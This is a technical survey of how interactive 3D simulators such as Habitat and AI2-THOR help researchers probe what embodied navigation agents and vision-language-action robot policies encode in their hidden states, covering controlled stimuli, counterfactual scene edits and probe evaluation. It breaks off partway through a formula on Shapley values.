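# Interactive 3D Simulators as Tools for Interpreting the Internal Representations of Embodied Agents

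## Embodied agents, their internal states, and the simulators they act in

An embodied agent is a learned system that receives sensor input from a body in a scene and chooses what that body does next. The body may be physical, such as a wheeled robot that searches a flat for a chair, or simulated, such as a cylinder that a neural network steers through a 3D scan of the same flat. The agent's actions affect its later input, so when it turns left, its camera shows a different wall. This distinguishes it from a network that labels photographs, whose answer has no effect on the next photograph.

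Most embodied agents learn from rewards or demonstrations, and their designers do not specify what they should remember about a room. An agent's hidden state is the set of numbers inside its network at a given moment. Researchers who interpret these agents try to determine what those numbers represent. A pattern in them might track the distance to the goal, or the position of a doorway that has left the camera's view, and it might or might not affect where the agent goes.

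Much of this work takes place in interactive simulators, which render a 3D scene, apply the agent's actions and return the changed scene. Researchers adopted simulators mainly for training. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such simulator and listed the problems with training on physical robots. Training cannot run faster than real time, a badly trained robot can damage itself or its surroundings, rare situations are hard to stage, and laboratories struggle to replicate each other's conditions. Habitat renders several thousand images per second on a single processor thread. Speed matters most for training, but experimenters need to be able to stage the same situation repeatedly.

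### One step of an episode

An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting position until the agent stops or runs out of time. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) trained a navigation agent in Habitat that makes a convenient example because its parts are standard. The agent must reach a point in an unfamiliar building without a map, and at every step its sensors give the point's location relative to its own position.

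1. The simulator renders the view from the agent's camera. Here it is an image of 256 by 256 pixels in which each pixel holds a distance rather than a colour.
2. A visual encoder, in this case a convolutional network, compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers.
3. A recurrent memory takes that list, the previous action and the relative position of the target, and combines them with what it held after the previous step. The result is a new hidden state of 512 numbers in each of two layers.
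4. A final layer turns the memory's output into a probability for each of four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, or stop. The agent picks one.
5. The simulator carries out the action and renders the next view.

The last of these steps is not trivial. When an agent in Habitat tries to move forward against a wall, it slides a short distance or does not move at all, so it cannot work out its position just by counting its commands.

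The memory is there because the camera shows so little. A corridor that the agent passed ten steps ago appears nowhere in the current image, though it may be the only way out of a dead end. Reinforcement learning researchers call this partial observability: the observation does not fix the state of the world. A recurrent network copes with it by feeding its own previous hidden state back in as an input. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), one of the two common designs, the update for each unit is

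hₜ = (1 − zₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + zₜ · nₜ

where hₜ₋₁ is the old value, nₜ is a candidate new value computed from the latest input and the old hidden state, and zₜ is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network also computes. With the gate near 0 the unit keeps its old value, so a number written at step 10 can survive to step 200. The other common design, the long short-term memory (LSTM) that Wijmans and colleagues used, has more gates and a second internal store, but the principle is the same.

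Such an agent can retain information from earlier images only through this memory. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) therefore studied their agents' 512-unit GRU rather than the visual encoder, which responds only to the current image.

### Vision-language-action models

Many recent robot arms instead run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the plate", into movements. A VLA usually starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on very large numbers of captioned images from the web. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the usual architecture. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred vectors, one per image patch. A language backbone, with 2 to 7 billion parameters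 in open models, processes those vectors together with the words of the instruction. An action output module then turns the result into commands for the robot.

The commands come in chunks, which are short sequences of consecutive movements. Predicting a whole chunk at once makes motion smoother, limits the build-up of errors, and means that a very large network doesn't have to run at every control step. For example, *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a model that runs its backbone once to produce 16 steps of movement on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks.

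Models differ in how they produce the chunk. OpenVLA divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins and assigns the bins to rarely used entries in the language model's vocabulary, so the backbone generates movements the same way it generates text. Other models add a separate, smaller network called an action expert, which starts from a chunk of random noise and turns it into a usable trajectory in a few steps. Researchers train this network by flow matching. They mix a demonstrated chunk A with noise ε to get (1 − τ)ε + τA, for τ between 0 and 1, and train the network to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. ScaleVLA's action head takes four steps to turn noise into a trajectory.

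*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied two models of this kind. In π0.5, the backbone combines a 400-million-parameter image encoder with a 2.6-billion-parameter language model, and the action expert has 300 million parameters. The expert shares the attention operation of the backbone's layers; attention is the mechanism by which one part of a transformer reads from another. In GR00T N1.7, the action module is a separate stack of 32 layers that reads the backbone's output through dedicated layers. By default, it attends to the words of the instruction only at every fourth layer.

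These details determine what a recording of hidden states means. A VLA has no single memory layer to record from, and a basic VLA has no recurrent memory. It maps the current images and instruction to a chunk of actions, so anything it registers about earlier steps must be recoverable from the current scene. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports recordings from three places: the language-model blocks of OpenVLA as it emits action tokens, the backbone of a second model as it reads images and the instruction, and that second model's action expert as it removes noise. The study omits the backbone's last layer because the model discards that layer's final output before the action expert can read it, so changing it could not affect the robot's actions. In a chunk predicted at time t, the entry at offset j is for time t + j, so hidden states from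 a single pass may have to be matched with several later moments in the episode.

### PointNav and ObjectNav

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which presents a working group's recommendations, defines two navigation tasks that recur in this field. In PointNav the goal is a coordinate, such as "5 m north and 10 m east of here", and in ObjectNav it is any object of a given category, such as "refrigerator". PointNav mostly requires knowledge of free space and obstacles, while ObjectNav also requires some knowledge of what a refrigerator looks like and which rooms tend to contain one.

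In both tasks the agent must end the episode with an explicit stop action. Anderson and colleagues required this so that an agent would get no credit for happening to pass the goal. In the Habitat version of PointNav, an episode succeeds if the agent stops within 0.2 m of the target, measured along the shortest walkable path, and within 500 actions. For ObjectNav, *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an episode succeeds if the agent stops at a place where its body fits, within about 1 m of the object's surface, and with the object in view. The paper also allowed a looser visibility rule, under which the agent only has to be able to see the object by turning its camera on the spot.

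The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed. SPL, short for success weighted by path length, also takes account of how direct the route was:

SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Take three episodes:

| Shortest path | Path taken | Outcome | Contribution to SPL |
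|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5 m | success | 1.0 |
| 6 m | 12 m | success | 0.5 |
| any | any | failure | 0 |

The success rate is 2/3, or 0.67, and the SPL is 1.5/3, or 0.5. An agent that took the shortest path in half its episodes and failed in the rest would also have an SPL of 0.5, which is a good reason to report both numbers.

SPL has known defects. Batra and colleagues pointed out that an agent that walks 30 m and stops just outside the permitted radius scores zero, the same as one that never moved, and that turning in place is not penalized. For ObjectNav, the shortest path leads to the nearest instance of the category. *StopWatch* (2026) objects that this reference path assumes the agent already knows where to go, which is never true in a search, and adds a variant that uses the path of an exploring expert instead. Success rates also depend on the distance threshold. *Embodied Agents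 Take Control* (2026), which tested general-purpose models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as navigators, counted ObjectNav stops within 1 m of an approved viewpoint as successes, whereas the original evaluator required 0.1 m. Results under the two rules are not comparable.

PointNav with perfect positioning has been nearly solved since 2019. After 2.5 billion steps of training, Wijmans and colleagues' best agent failed about one validation episode in a thousand and took routes within 3% of the shortest possible. PointNav agents are good subjects for interpretation because they work well and it is not obvious how.

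An agent's success rate does not always show whether it can see. Savva and colleagues trained one PointNav agent with a colour camera and another with no camera, and tested both on unseen buildings from Gibson, a collection of scans. Both agents received their exact position. The agent with the camera succeeded in 64% of episodes and the blind one in 62%, while an agent with a depth sensor instead succeeded in 89%. The blind agent appeared to get by on following walls.

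### What the simulator stores and the agent never receives

A simulator must already hold a complete description of a room to draw it, and this description is the simulator ground truth. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) describes how an interactive simulator of furnished rooms exports this information. After each action, the game engine captures the screen, records the current state of the objects in the scene, sends both to the experimenter's code, and waits for the next command. The simulation is paused during this wait, so there is time to copy every number in the agent's network.

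AI2-THOR's *environment state* documentation lists, for each object, its position and rotation, its distance from the camera, its mass and materials, whether it is hot or cold, whether it is moving, and which container it is in. On request, the simulator also returns every position in the scene that the agent could reach. The agent normally receives only the image. A later version of the paper, *AI2-THOR* (2017), explains that most tasks would be trivial if the agent also had this other information. Training code does use it, for example to compute rewards.

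Experimenters use the simulator's record to check what an agent's hidden state encodes. Dwivedi and colleagues saved the GRU's hidden state at each step together with facts from the record: the distance and direction of the target, whether the target was visible, which nearby points were reachable, and whether the agent had been at this spot before. They could then test whether the hidden state predicted these facts. People steered the agents and bumped into things on purpose, because a well-trained agent makes so few mistakes that collisions and revisits rarely occur in its own episodes.

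A simulator's labels don't always have their everyday meanings, so it helps to check the definitions. In AI2-THOR, an object counts as "visible" only if it is in the camera's view, within 1.5 m by default, and in the path of a ray sent out from the camera. A refrigerator in plain sight across the kitchen is therefore labeled not visible. If a hidden state predicts this label, the finding is about nearness as well as sight.

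Full control over the scene matters as much as the record. AI2-THOR's *set object states* page describes a command that returns objects to their poses from an earlier run, so an experimenter can restore a scene, change one thing in it, and run the agent again. This is much harder in physical buildings. Sadek, Bono and colleagues scanned a French castle and an office building, trained agents in the scans, and then sent a robot through the real rooms (*An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, 2021). By the time of the tests, furniture had moved, some objects were gone, and new ones had appeared.

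### Three separate questions

Suppose an agent avoids a table, and a researcher suspects that its hidden state holds the table's position. The suspicion contains three questions, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Is the fact present in the hidden state?
2. Does the agent use it?
3. Does the same hold on a physical robot?

Researchers test whether an agent's hidden state contains a fact by training a probe, a small separate model, to predict the fact from the hidden state and checking its predictions against the simulator's ground truth. A positive result is more interesting when the agent did not receive the fact as input. Dwivedi and colleagues' PointNav agents received the distance to the target at every step, so finding that distance in their memory is not very surprising. Their ObjectNav agents received only the name of the target's category and images, so any information about distance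 had to come from the images.

A network can encode information that does not affect its actions, so testing whether an agent uses that information requires changing the scene or the hidden state and observing its behaviour. The amount of change inside the network does not reliably indicate how much behaviour will change. Wulff and Cangelosi reversed words such as "left" and "right" in LIBERO instructions, then measured how far the hidden states in the action module shifted overall and how strongly the shift affected the predicted movement. In GR00T N1.7, the reversal had some of the largest effects on movement of any change they tried, although the overall arrangement of the hidden states stayed comparatively stable. They did not clearly see the same pattern in π0.5. Because their measure compares predictions with recorded demonstrations, it shows that the words influenced the movement but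 not whether the model understood them correctly.

An agent's behaviour can change between a simulator and a physical building, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap. Sadek and colleagues ran the same networks in both. In the office, an agent trained only on scans of other buildings succeeded in all ten simulated episodes but only five of the ten physical ones. In the castle, eight of eleven episodes succeeded in simulation and all eleven succeeded on the robot. An agent with further training on a scan of the office succeeded there every time in both settings, with an SPL of 0.94 in simulation and 0.92 on the robot. Ten or eleven episodes is a small sample, and even matching scores would not show that the hidden states match, since the blind agent and the one with the colour camera also had nearly matching scores. A claim about what a robot's hidden state contains therefore has to rest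 on hidden states recorded from the robot.

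## Controlled stimuli: what a simulator lets an experimenter fix and vary

Suppose a probe predicts from an agent's hidden state, with 80% accuracy, whether the target is visible. The hidden state may encode visibility, or it may encode something that usually goes with visibility, such as how close the target is. Distance would then be a confound, a second factor that varies with the one under study and could explain the result. A controlled stimulus is a scene or episode in which the experimenter varies one chosen factor and holds the others fixed or balances them.

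An invented example shows how much a confound can matter. An experimenter records 100 frames near the target and 100 far from it:

| | Target visible | Target hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 80 | 20 |
| Far | 20 | 80 |

If the target is visible in 80 of 100 near frames and 20 of 100 far frames, a rule that ignores the image and predicts "visible" for near targets and "not visible" for far ones is right 80% of the time. A probe could reach the same score on a hidden state that encoded only distance. If the experimenter crosses the two factors, with 50 frames for each combination of distance and visibility, the rule is right only half the time. Any score reliably above 50% must then come from something other than distance.

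An experimenter who has only recordings must discard frames to balance the data. The smallest cells hold 20 frames each, so only 80 of the 200 frames would remain. In a simulator, the experimenter can instead create more of the rare cases by placing a screen in front of a near target or clearing the view to a far one. The screen can become a new confound if it appears only when the target is hidden. One fix is to keep the screen in every frame and place it beside the target when the target should be visible.

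Some confounds are built into the simulator's labels. AI2-THOR's "visible" label has a distance limit, so no staging can produce an object that is both beyond that limit and labeled visible. Dwivedi and colleagues also recorded the percentage of the image that the target covers, using a mask that assigns each pixel to an object. This percentage is above zero for any object with pixels in the image, however far away it is, so an experimenter can cross this measure with distance.

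Default settings can also make two factors vary together. The first version of AI2-THOR has 30 kinds of bread, but according to *AI2-THOR* the scene number determines which kind appears. A hidden state that seems to encode the kind of bread may therefore encode only which kitchen the agent is in. The simulator's randomizer moves the loaf around the room, which removes the link between bread and position, but the kind of bread still depends on the kitchen.

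### What each simulator lets an experimenter change

Simulators differ most in where their rooms come from. Artists modelled AI2-THOR's original 120 rooms by hand from reference photographs. Each interactable object is a separate model with its own states, so an experimenter can open the microwave, slice the bread or turn on the tap.

Habitat usually loads scans of real buildings from collections such as Gibson, Matterport3D and HM3D. The experimenter chooses the building, the starting point, the goal and the camera, but the furniture stays where it was when the building was scanned. In *Habitat 2.0*, Szot, Clegg and colleagues (2021) gave this as their reason for rebuilding a scanned apartment from separate objects. The original Gibson simulator had the same limitation because, according to *Interactive Gibson Benchmark (iGibson 0.5)* (2019), neither its renderer nor its scans allowed anything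 in the environment to change. The new version replaced the renderer and added doors, chairs and tables that a robot can push. *iGibson 1.0* (2020) describes its successor, which has 15 interactive copies of real homes with 108 rooms in total. This simulator can also change an object's shape or material, so an experimenter could show an agent the same chair in the same place, first in wood and then in metal.

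LIBERO's scenes are mostly tabletops. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) lists it as having 20 scenes and 130 tasks, with realistic physics but without realistic rendering or room-sized scenes. Its objects are ready-made models, so an experimenter can move the mug and leave the plate where it is.

| Simulator | Source of the scenes | Easy to change | Main limit for controlled stimuli |
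|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-THOR | Rooms modelled by artists | Object positions and states | Simplified grasping |
| Habitat with Gibson, Matterport3D or HM3D | Scans of real buildings | Building, start, goal, camera | Objects cannot move |
| Habitat 2.0 with ReplicaCAD | Artists' copy of one real apartment | Furniture layout, clutter, doors and drawers | A single apartment |
| iGibson 1.0 | Copies of 15 real homes | Positions, materials, shapes | Few homes |
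| LIBERO | Ready-made tabletop scenes | Individual objects | Not photorealistic |

Such ratings depend on who gives them. The table of features in *AI2-THOR* lists physics among the simulator's strengths, while Kim and colleagues say it lacks realistic physics and point out that such simulators often let an agent pick things up without simulating the contact. This hardly matters for an agent that only walks around a room, but an experimenter studying a policy that has to close a gripper on a mug might want to vary the contact, which is impossible if the simulator omits it.

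### Realism against editability

For years, the most realistic scenes were also the hardest to edit. *AI2-THOR* compares simulators and describes MINOS, an older navigation simulator, as photorealistic but not customizable when it used Matterport3D scans of buildings. With SUNCG's synthetic houses, MINOS was customizable but not photorealistic.

A scanned room is hard to edit because the scan records only the surfaces that the camera saw. The floor under the sofa is missing, and the sofa's shadow is part of the carpet's recorded colour. To make a real room editable, someone has to model each object separately. Szot and colleagues' artists spent more than 900 hours on one apartment and its 92 objects. *ProcTHOR* (2022) reports that ten large hand-built houses took about 320 hours. Editable simulators also tended to run more slowly. Szot and colleagues list about 3,000 steps per second for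 Habitat with scans, 100 for iGibson and 30 to 60 for AI2-THOR, though the figures come from different hardware. Their own simulator ran at about 1,400.

The 900 hours of work produced something close to a set of controlled stimuli. An artist arranged the apartment's large furniture in five new ways, then each arrangement was given 20 smaller variations, such as swapping a sofa with two chairs. Including the five arrangements themselves, the 105 layouts have the same walls and objects, so a new style of furniture cannot explain a change in an agent's hidden state from one layout to another.

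Procedural generation, in which a program furnishes the rooms, takes much less work. Kim and colleagues assembled more than 230,000 scenes, including AI2-THOR's, most of which were generated by hand-written rules or a language model. The same scene loads into three simulators, so an experimenter can hold the layout fixed and change only the renderer or the physics. Their benchmark also contains a minimal contrast, a task in which several copies of a bowl or similar container differ only in colour and the instruction names the colour.

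However, a generator's rules also introduce confounds. In one of these collections, the program places large objects where they don't block the way between doors, so a large object is also evidence about where the doors are. Comparisons between two collections are also uncontrolled. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing a policy's results on a collection with a closed list of categories and one with an open list, to test whether the policy can search for an unrestricted range of objects. But the open collection also has different kinds of rooms and more clutter, either of which could lower the score.

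By 2026, a different kind of scan, Gaussian splatting, had made realism easier to achieve. It represents a scene as a very large number of soft-edged coloured blobs, which software adjusts until they reproduce a set of photographs. *Habitat-GS* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added such scenes to Habitat. In 7,425 pairwise comparisons, people judged the splat image more realistic than one from a conventional scan 61.9% of the time. The two sets of images came from different collections of rooms, so the rooms may explain some of the preference. These scenes are for navigation, and their furniture is no easier to move than in an older scan. The simulated people can move, and each has a realistic appearance for the camera and a set of invisible capsules for collisions, because a cloud of blobs has no definite surface to bump into. A separate map of walkable floor determines where the agent can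 go, so an experimenter who changes the look of a room has to change the map as well.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *φ-RIE*, tried to make the splats themselves movable. In their example, a robot lifts a cup from a table. The software has to separate the cup's splats from the table's, invent the underside of the cup and the patch of tabletop beneath it, and keep the image consistent with the physics. The lighting captured in the original photographs doesn't update when the cup moves. An optional filter makes the result look more natural but does not compute correct shadows.

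Such a conversion can change an object enough to lower a robot policy's success rate. Yang and colleagues replaced objects in simulated kitchens with reconstructions of them and ran the same policy on both. The policy succeeded in 385 of 480 trials (80%) with the original objects, but in only 128 with the reconstructions. Excluding the 160 trials for which the software produced no usable object, the success rate with reconstructions was still only 40%. An experimenter who edits a converted scene should therefore compare it with an unedited conversion, not with the original.

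*LIVIN* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best current attempt to combine realism with editability. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt 30 lived-in homes object by object from photographs and scans, and people checked and corrected every stage. The homes contain 12,808 objects, of which 1,559 have moving parts such as doors and drawers. When raters chose the most realistic scenes, these homes got 55% of the choices, against 21% for HSSD, which artists designed, 8% for ProcTHOR and 4% for ReplicaCAD. Parts of the homes are still guesses, because an image generator first paints an unobstructed picture of each object without moving parts, and another model builds the 3D shape from that picture.

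Lived-in rooms are also harder to control, because moving a bowl in a crowded kitchen is likely to hide one object and reveal another. Xu and colleagues report 3.7 objects per square metre, about ten times as many as in ReplicaCAD.

### Erasing an object, re-rendering a scene, re-running the physics

Many experiments need counterfactuals, versions of a scene that differ from the original in one chosen respect. Researchers have made them in at least three ways, and each leaves different factors uncontrolled.

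The most direct method is to edit a photograph. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate a written reason before they steer. They found the object named in the reason, such as a stopped truck, marked it in every relevant frame from every camera, and used an image model to paint over it. Five people rated three such tools on a five-point scale. The highest-rated tool, which also removes shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. The team still had to discard some edits, such as one that removed a car but left the red glare of its taillights.

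The road shown where the truck stood is plausible but invented. A more serious problem is that Manalu and colleagues left the record of the car's own recent motion unchanged. If the car had been braking for the truck, the record still shows it braking, now for no apparent reason. Other drivers in the picture may also still be steering around the space where the truck was. And because the frames are recordings, the model's decision never affects which frames it receives next.

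Re-rendering a scene avoids having to paint in the background behind a removed object. *SceneForge* (Li, Wicks and colleagues, 2026) edits a 3D scene and then renders it again, so the object's shadow and reflection disappear with it and the surface behind it appears as it was modelled. The camera can move freely, and every view of the edited room is consistent with the others. However, objects depend on each other, so if the experimenter removes a side table, something has to happen to the lamp on it. SceneForge tracks which objects support which and can treat them as a group, but then the scene loses two objects and perhaps a light source that affected every pixel. Removing another object of similar size would show how much of an agent's response is due to changing the image at all. A re-rendered image also shows only one moment, not what would have happened next.

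Finding that out requires running the physics again. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 50 scenes in which one collision leads to another. They then made 2,832 variants by deleting, moving or resizing a single object or changing its mass, and simulated each variant from the start. They used the variants to test video-generation models, but the method would suit agents too.

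The first frame is identical in both versions of a mass variant, so if an agent's hidden states already differ at that frame, the cause must be randomness or a mistake in the set-up. Later differences can come only from how things moved. Resizing is messier because a larger object makes contact in different places, and the experimenter has to decide whether to make it heavier too.

A drawback of re-simulation is that one change at the start can lead to many by the end. Removing one block, for example, may prevent a whole chain of collisions, so that a late frame differs from the original in a dozen ways. The video study therefore scores separately whether the motion that should change does change and whether the rest stays the same. The physics is also only as accurate as the simulator, and these scenes contain only rigid bodies, with no cloth or liquids.

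### Agents that choose what they see

In an ordinary vision experiment, the researcher shows every network the same images, but an embodied agent's own actions determine which images it sees. If two agents start at the same doorway and one turns left while the other turns right, they may see no frames in common for the rest of the episode. Any difference between their hidden states could then come from the networks or from the images.

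If moving a chair in a scene makes an agent take another route, most of what it sees afterwards differs from the original episode because of the route. The two episodes are closely comparable only up to the first step at which the agent's actions differ. Many agents also choose their actions partly at random, so even identical scenes can produce different episodes unless the experimenter fixes the random numbers.

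One remedy is to move every agent along the same recorded path. At each step the simulator renders the view from the next point on the path, the agent processes it and updates its memory, and the experimenter ignores the action the agent would have chosen. Dwivedi and colleagues did this with their recorded human-steered paths, partly to compare agents fairly. It also let them run untrained networks on the same frames. An untrained network choosing its own actions would mostly move aimlessly and see very little.

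Some agents, including the one that Wijmans and colleagues trained, receive their previous action as an input. When replaying a recording to such an agent, the experimenter has to supply the recorded action, not the one the agent chose. Otherwise the agent's memory could combine a command to turn left with the view after a turn to the right.

However, the agents are now on paths they would not take, with collisions and revisits that their training did little to prepare them for. A probe might find a fact in the hidden state on the recorded path that is absent when the agent steers, or miss one that is normally present. The path also introduces confounds. For example, a person who walks towards the target gets closer over time, so a probe can predict distance from the number of steps taken.

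An experimenter can reduce the problem by counting how often the agent would have chosen the recorded action anyway, and by being more cautious about frames where it would have chosen differently. The experimenter can also record each agent's own episodes and replay them through the others, so that every path is one that at least one agent chose. But there seems to be no way to give two agents identical images while leaving both free to choose their actions.

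### Controlling everything an agent has ever seen

Forced paths control what an agent sees during the test but not what it saw in training, which may explain far more. Researchers who study newborn animals have an established method for controlling early experience, called controlled rearing, in which they decide everything the animal sees from birth. Chicks suit this method well because they can walk on their first day. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes how the experimenter hatched chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move them to their chambers, so that the first thing the chicks saw was part of the experiment.

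Researchers can do the same with artificial agents in a simulator. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021), ten agents grew up together in a virtual environment and ten others grew up alone. When the researchers tested them all in the same environment, only the agents that had grown up together moved as a group, although they received no external reward for doing so.

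Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, went further by matching the agents' rearing to that of real chicks. The chicks had spent a week in a bare chamber where a screen showed one object rocking through 60° every six seconds. The test was whether they would still prefer that object to an unfamiliar one when they saw it from new angles. The researchers rebuilt the chamber in a game engine and trained 312 agents there, rewarding them only for seeing something new. The object was recognized from new angles by 87% of the chicks and 5% of the agents.

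Pak and colleagues put chicks and agents in matching rooms but did not match the images they saw, because each agent chose where to look. Even agents with the same learning algorithm in the same chamber turned out very differently. Some of the gap between chicks and agents may therefore come from what the agents happened to look at, rather than from how well they learn.

To give different networks the same images, an experimenter has to script the movement rather than let each network choose it. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) describes a scripted virtual chick that walks to a random spot while facing the object, turns its head for several seconds, and repeats this until it has collected 80,000 images. A network then learns from these images. The network never acts, so it isn't an embodied agent, but the experimenter knows every image it received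 and can change its whole visual history.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, used this method to ask why networks come to group objects by shape. They crossed four shapes with four colours in their test objects, so that neither predicted the other. A network groups by colour if its internal responses to a red cube are more similar to its responses to a red ball than to its responses to a blue cube. Untrained transformers grouped by colour, but after training on 80,000 views of a single rotating object, all but the smallest grouped by shape.

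They then changed the history:

| Change to the training images | Did the transformers learn to group by shape? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, except the smallest |
| Same images in random order | No |
| No head movements | Only partly |
| Jumps between 49 fixed spots, with no views in between | Only partly |

The shuffled condition is the best controlled because only the order of the images differs. Its result is also the least surprising, because the training method teaches the network to respond similarly to images that are close together in time. Removing head movements changes more than one thing, because the virtual chick then stares straight at the object, which keeps the object in the middle of the picture and makes its appearance less varied.

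These effects depend on the type of network and on chance. Convolutional networks, whose design includes assumptions about the layout of images, learned to group by shape in nearly every condition except the shuffled one. In another condition, which kept the virtual chick at roughly the same distance from the object, a single transformer unexpectedly succeeded. When Pandey and colleagues trained ten more like it, four succeeded, compared with nine of ten with the full set of views. Training only one network per condition could easily have led to the wrong conclusion.

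The simulation matches a chick's experience less closely than the replica chamber suggests. The images are an estimate of what a chick could have seen, and during training the software also cropped and blurred them at random, turned some of them grey and altered the colours of most, which no chick experiences. In a separate experiment with video from cameras on people's heads, transformers trained without any such alterations kept grouping by colour. Of the five kinds of alteration, only the two that affect colour helped them learn shape. Pandey and colleagues then replaced all five with a crude model of the human retina, which keeps colour in a small central area and turns the rest of the image grey. All but the smallest transformers again learned to group by shape, as long as the coloured area was small.

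## Decoding facts about the world from hidden states

A controlled stimulus fixes what an agent sees. To find out what the agent's hidden state then contains, researchers train probes. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. If h is the list of numbers in the hidden state, the probe's estimate of a quantity such as the distance to the target is

ŷ = w · h + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to bring the estimates as close as possible to the simulator ground truth, while the agent's network stays frozen. For a memory of 512 units, the probe has 513 adjustable numbers. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a drawer is open, the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum z into a probability.

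Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true case than to a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For quantities, researchers often report

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value and ȳ is its average. A probe that always guessed the average would score 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data.

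### Testing a probe on new scenes

An agent's view changes little from one step to the next, so if an experimenter shuffles the recorded frames and sets a fifth aside for testing, nearly every test frame has close neighbours in the training set. A flexible probe can then score well by matching each test frame to a neighbour and copying its label. Experimenters usually prevent this by holding out whole episodes, rooms or tasks. Holding out episodes alone may not be enough, because a probe that works on new episodes in a familiar kitchen may have memorised the kitchen.

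Even a careful split between training and test data can leave the two sides with parts in common. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language models, tested probes on comparisons between numbers and kept each pair of numbers on one side of the split. The probes still scored 0.86 to 0.89 on an untrained network. Individual numbers appeared on both sides, so a probe could learn a value for each number itself instead of reading it from the network. The equivalent in a simulated kitchen would be a test episode with a new arrangement of the same mug and plate used in training.

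### iSEE: probing navigation agents

Dwivedi and colleagues applied their method, iSEE (Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts), to four agents trained in AI2-THOR, two for ObjectNav and two for PointNav. In each pair, one agent's visual encoder was ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet and kept frozen. The other agent had a small convolutional encoder trained along with the rest of the agent.

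| Agent | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav, ResNet-18 | 0.458 | 0.230 |
| ObjectNav, small encoder | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| PointNav, ResNet-18 | 0.925 | 0.755 |
| PointNav, small encoder | 0.878 | 0.712 |

Each agent had an untrained counterpart with the same architecture and random GRU weights. The counterparts with a ResNet-18 kept its ImageNet weights, so they were untrained only in navigation. All eight networks followed the same human-steered paths, 59 episodes in the training rooms and 42 in the validation rooms. With almost 500 steps per episode, this gave about 28,000 samples for training the probes and 20,000 for testing them. Neighbouring samples are very similar, so the effective sample size is much smaller.

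Dwivedi and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees as probes, training one for each fact. A decision tree sorts samples by comparing single units with thresholds, and boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. These probes can detect relations that a weighted sum misses, such as a fact that holds only when two units are both high. The reachability facts concerned 36 points around the agent, spaced every 30° at three distances.

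The clearest results came from the ObjectNav agent with the ResNet-18. For the nearest point straight ahead, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth and an AUC of 0.75. The signal is modest, since that correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variance. Scores were lower for points further round towards the agent's back, as expected with a forward-facing camera.

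| Fact | ObjectNav agent with ResNet-18 | PointNav agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability ahead | Decodable, better than in untrained networks | Decodable, but also in untrained networks |
| Distance and direction of the target | Decodable, better than in untrained networks | Decodable, but supplied by a sensor |
| Whether the agent has been here before | Decodable, better than in untrained networks | Not decodable |
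| Distance from the start | Barely better than in untrained networks | Decodable, unlike in untrained networks |
| Collisions | Barely better than in untrained networks | Not decodable |

Target visibility, which applies only to ObjectNav, was also easier to decode after training. The probes' scores for visibility, visit history and reachability rose as the agent trained. This makes it more likely that these facts help with the task, though a network can also start to encode information that doesn't help as it improves.

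The PointNav results show why probes should also be tested on untrained networks. Probes could decode reachability in every direction from these networks. Dwivedi and colleagues suspected that the information came from the sensor that gives the target's position, so they tested the inputs separately. When they replaced the images with zeros, the probes did best on points behind the agent. This is probably because a change in the target's distance means the agent has just moved, so the place it came from must be reachable. An untrained recurrent network can preserve this clue because it still mixes its inputs and carries them forward for a while.

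They then replaced the sensor's output with noise and kept the images. Points in view became easier to decode than points behind, as in ObjectNav. But the trained agent with the ResNet-18 did no better than its untrained counterpart, so features learned from photographs were sufficient. Navigation training clearly improved the decoding of free space straight ahead only with the small encoder. Without the untrained networks for comparison, all of these scores could have been mistaken for evidence of what PointNav agents learn about rooms.

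### Dividing the credit among units

A successful probe on 512 units does not show which of them matter. Dwivedi and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are units and the payoff is the probe's output for one sample. The value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ [f(P ∪ {i}) − f(P)]

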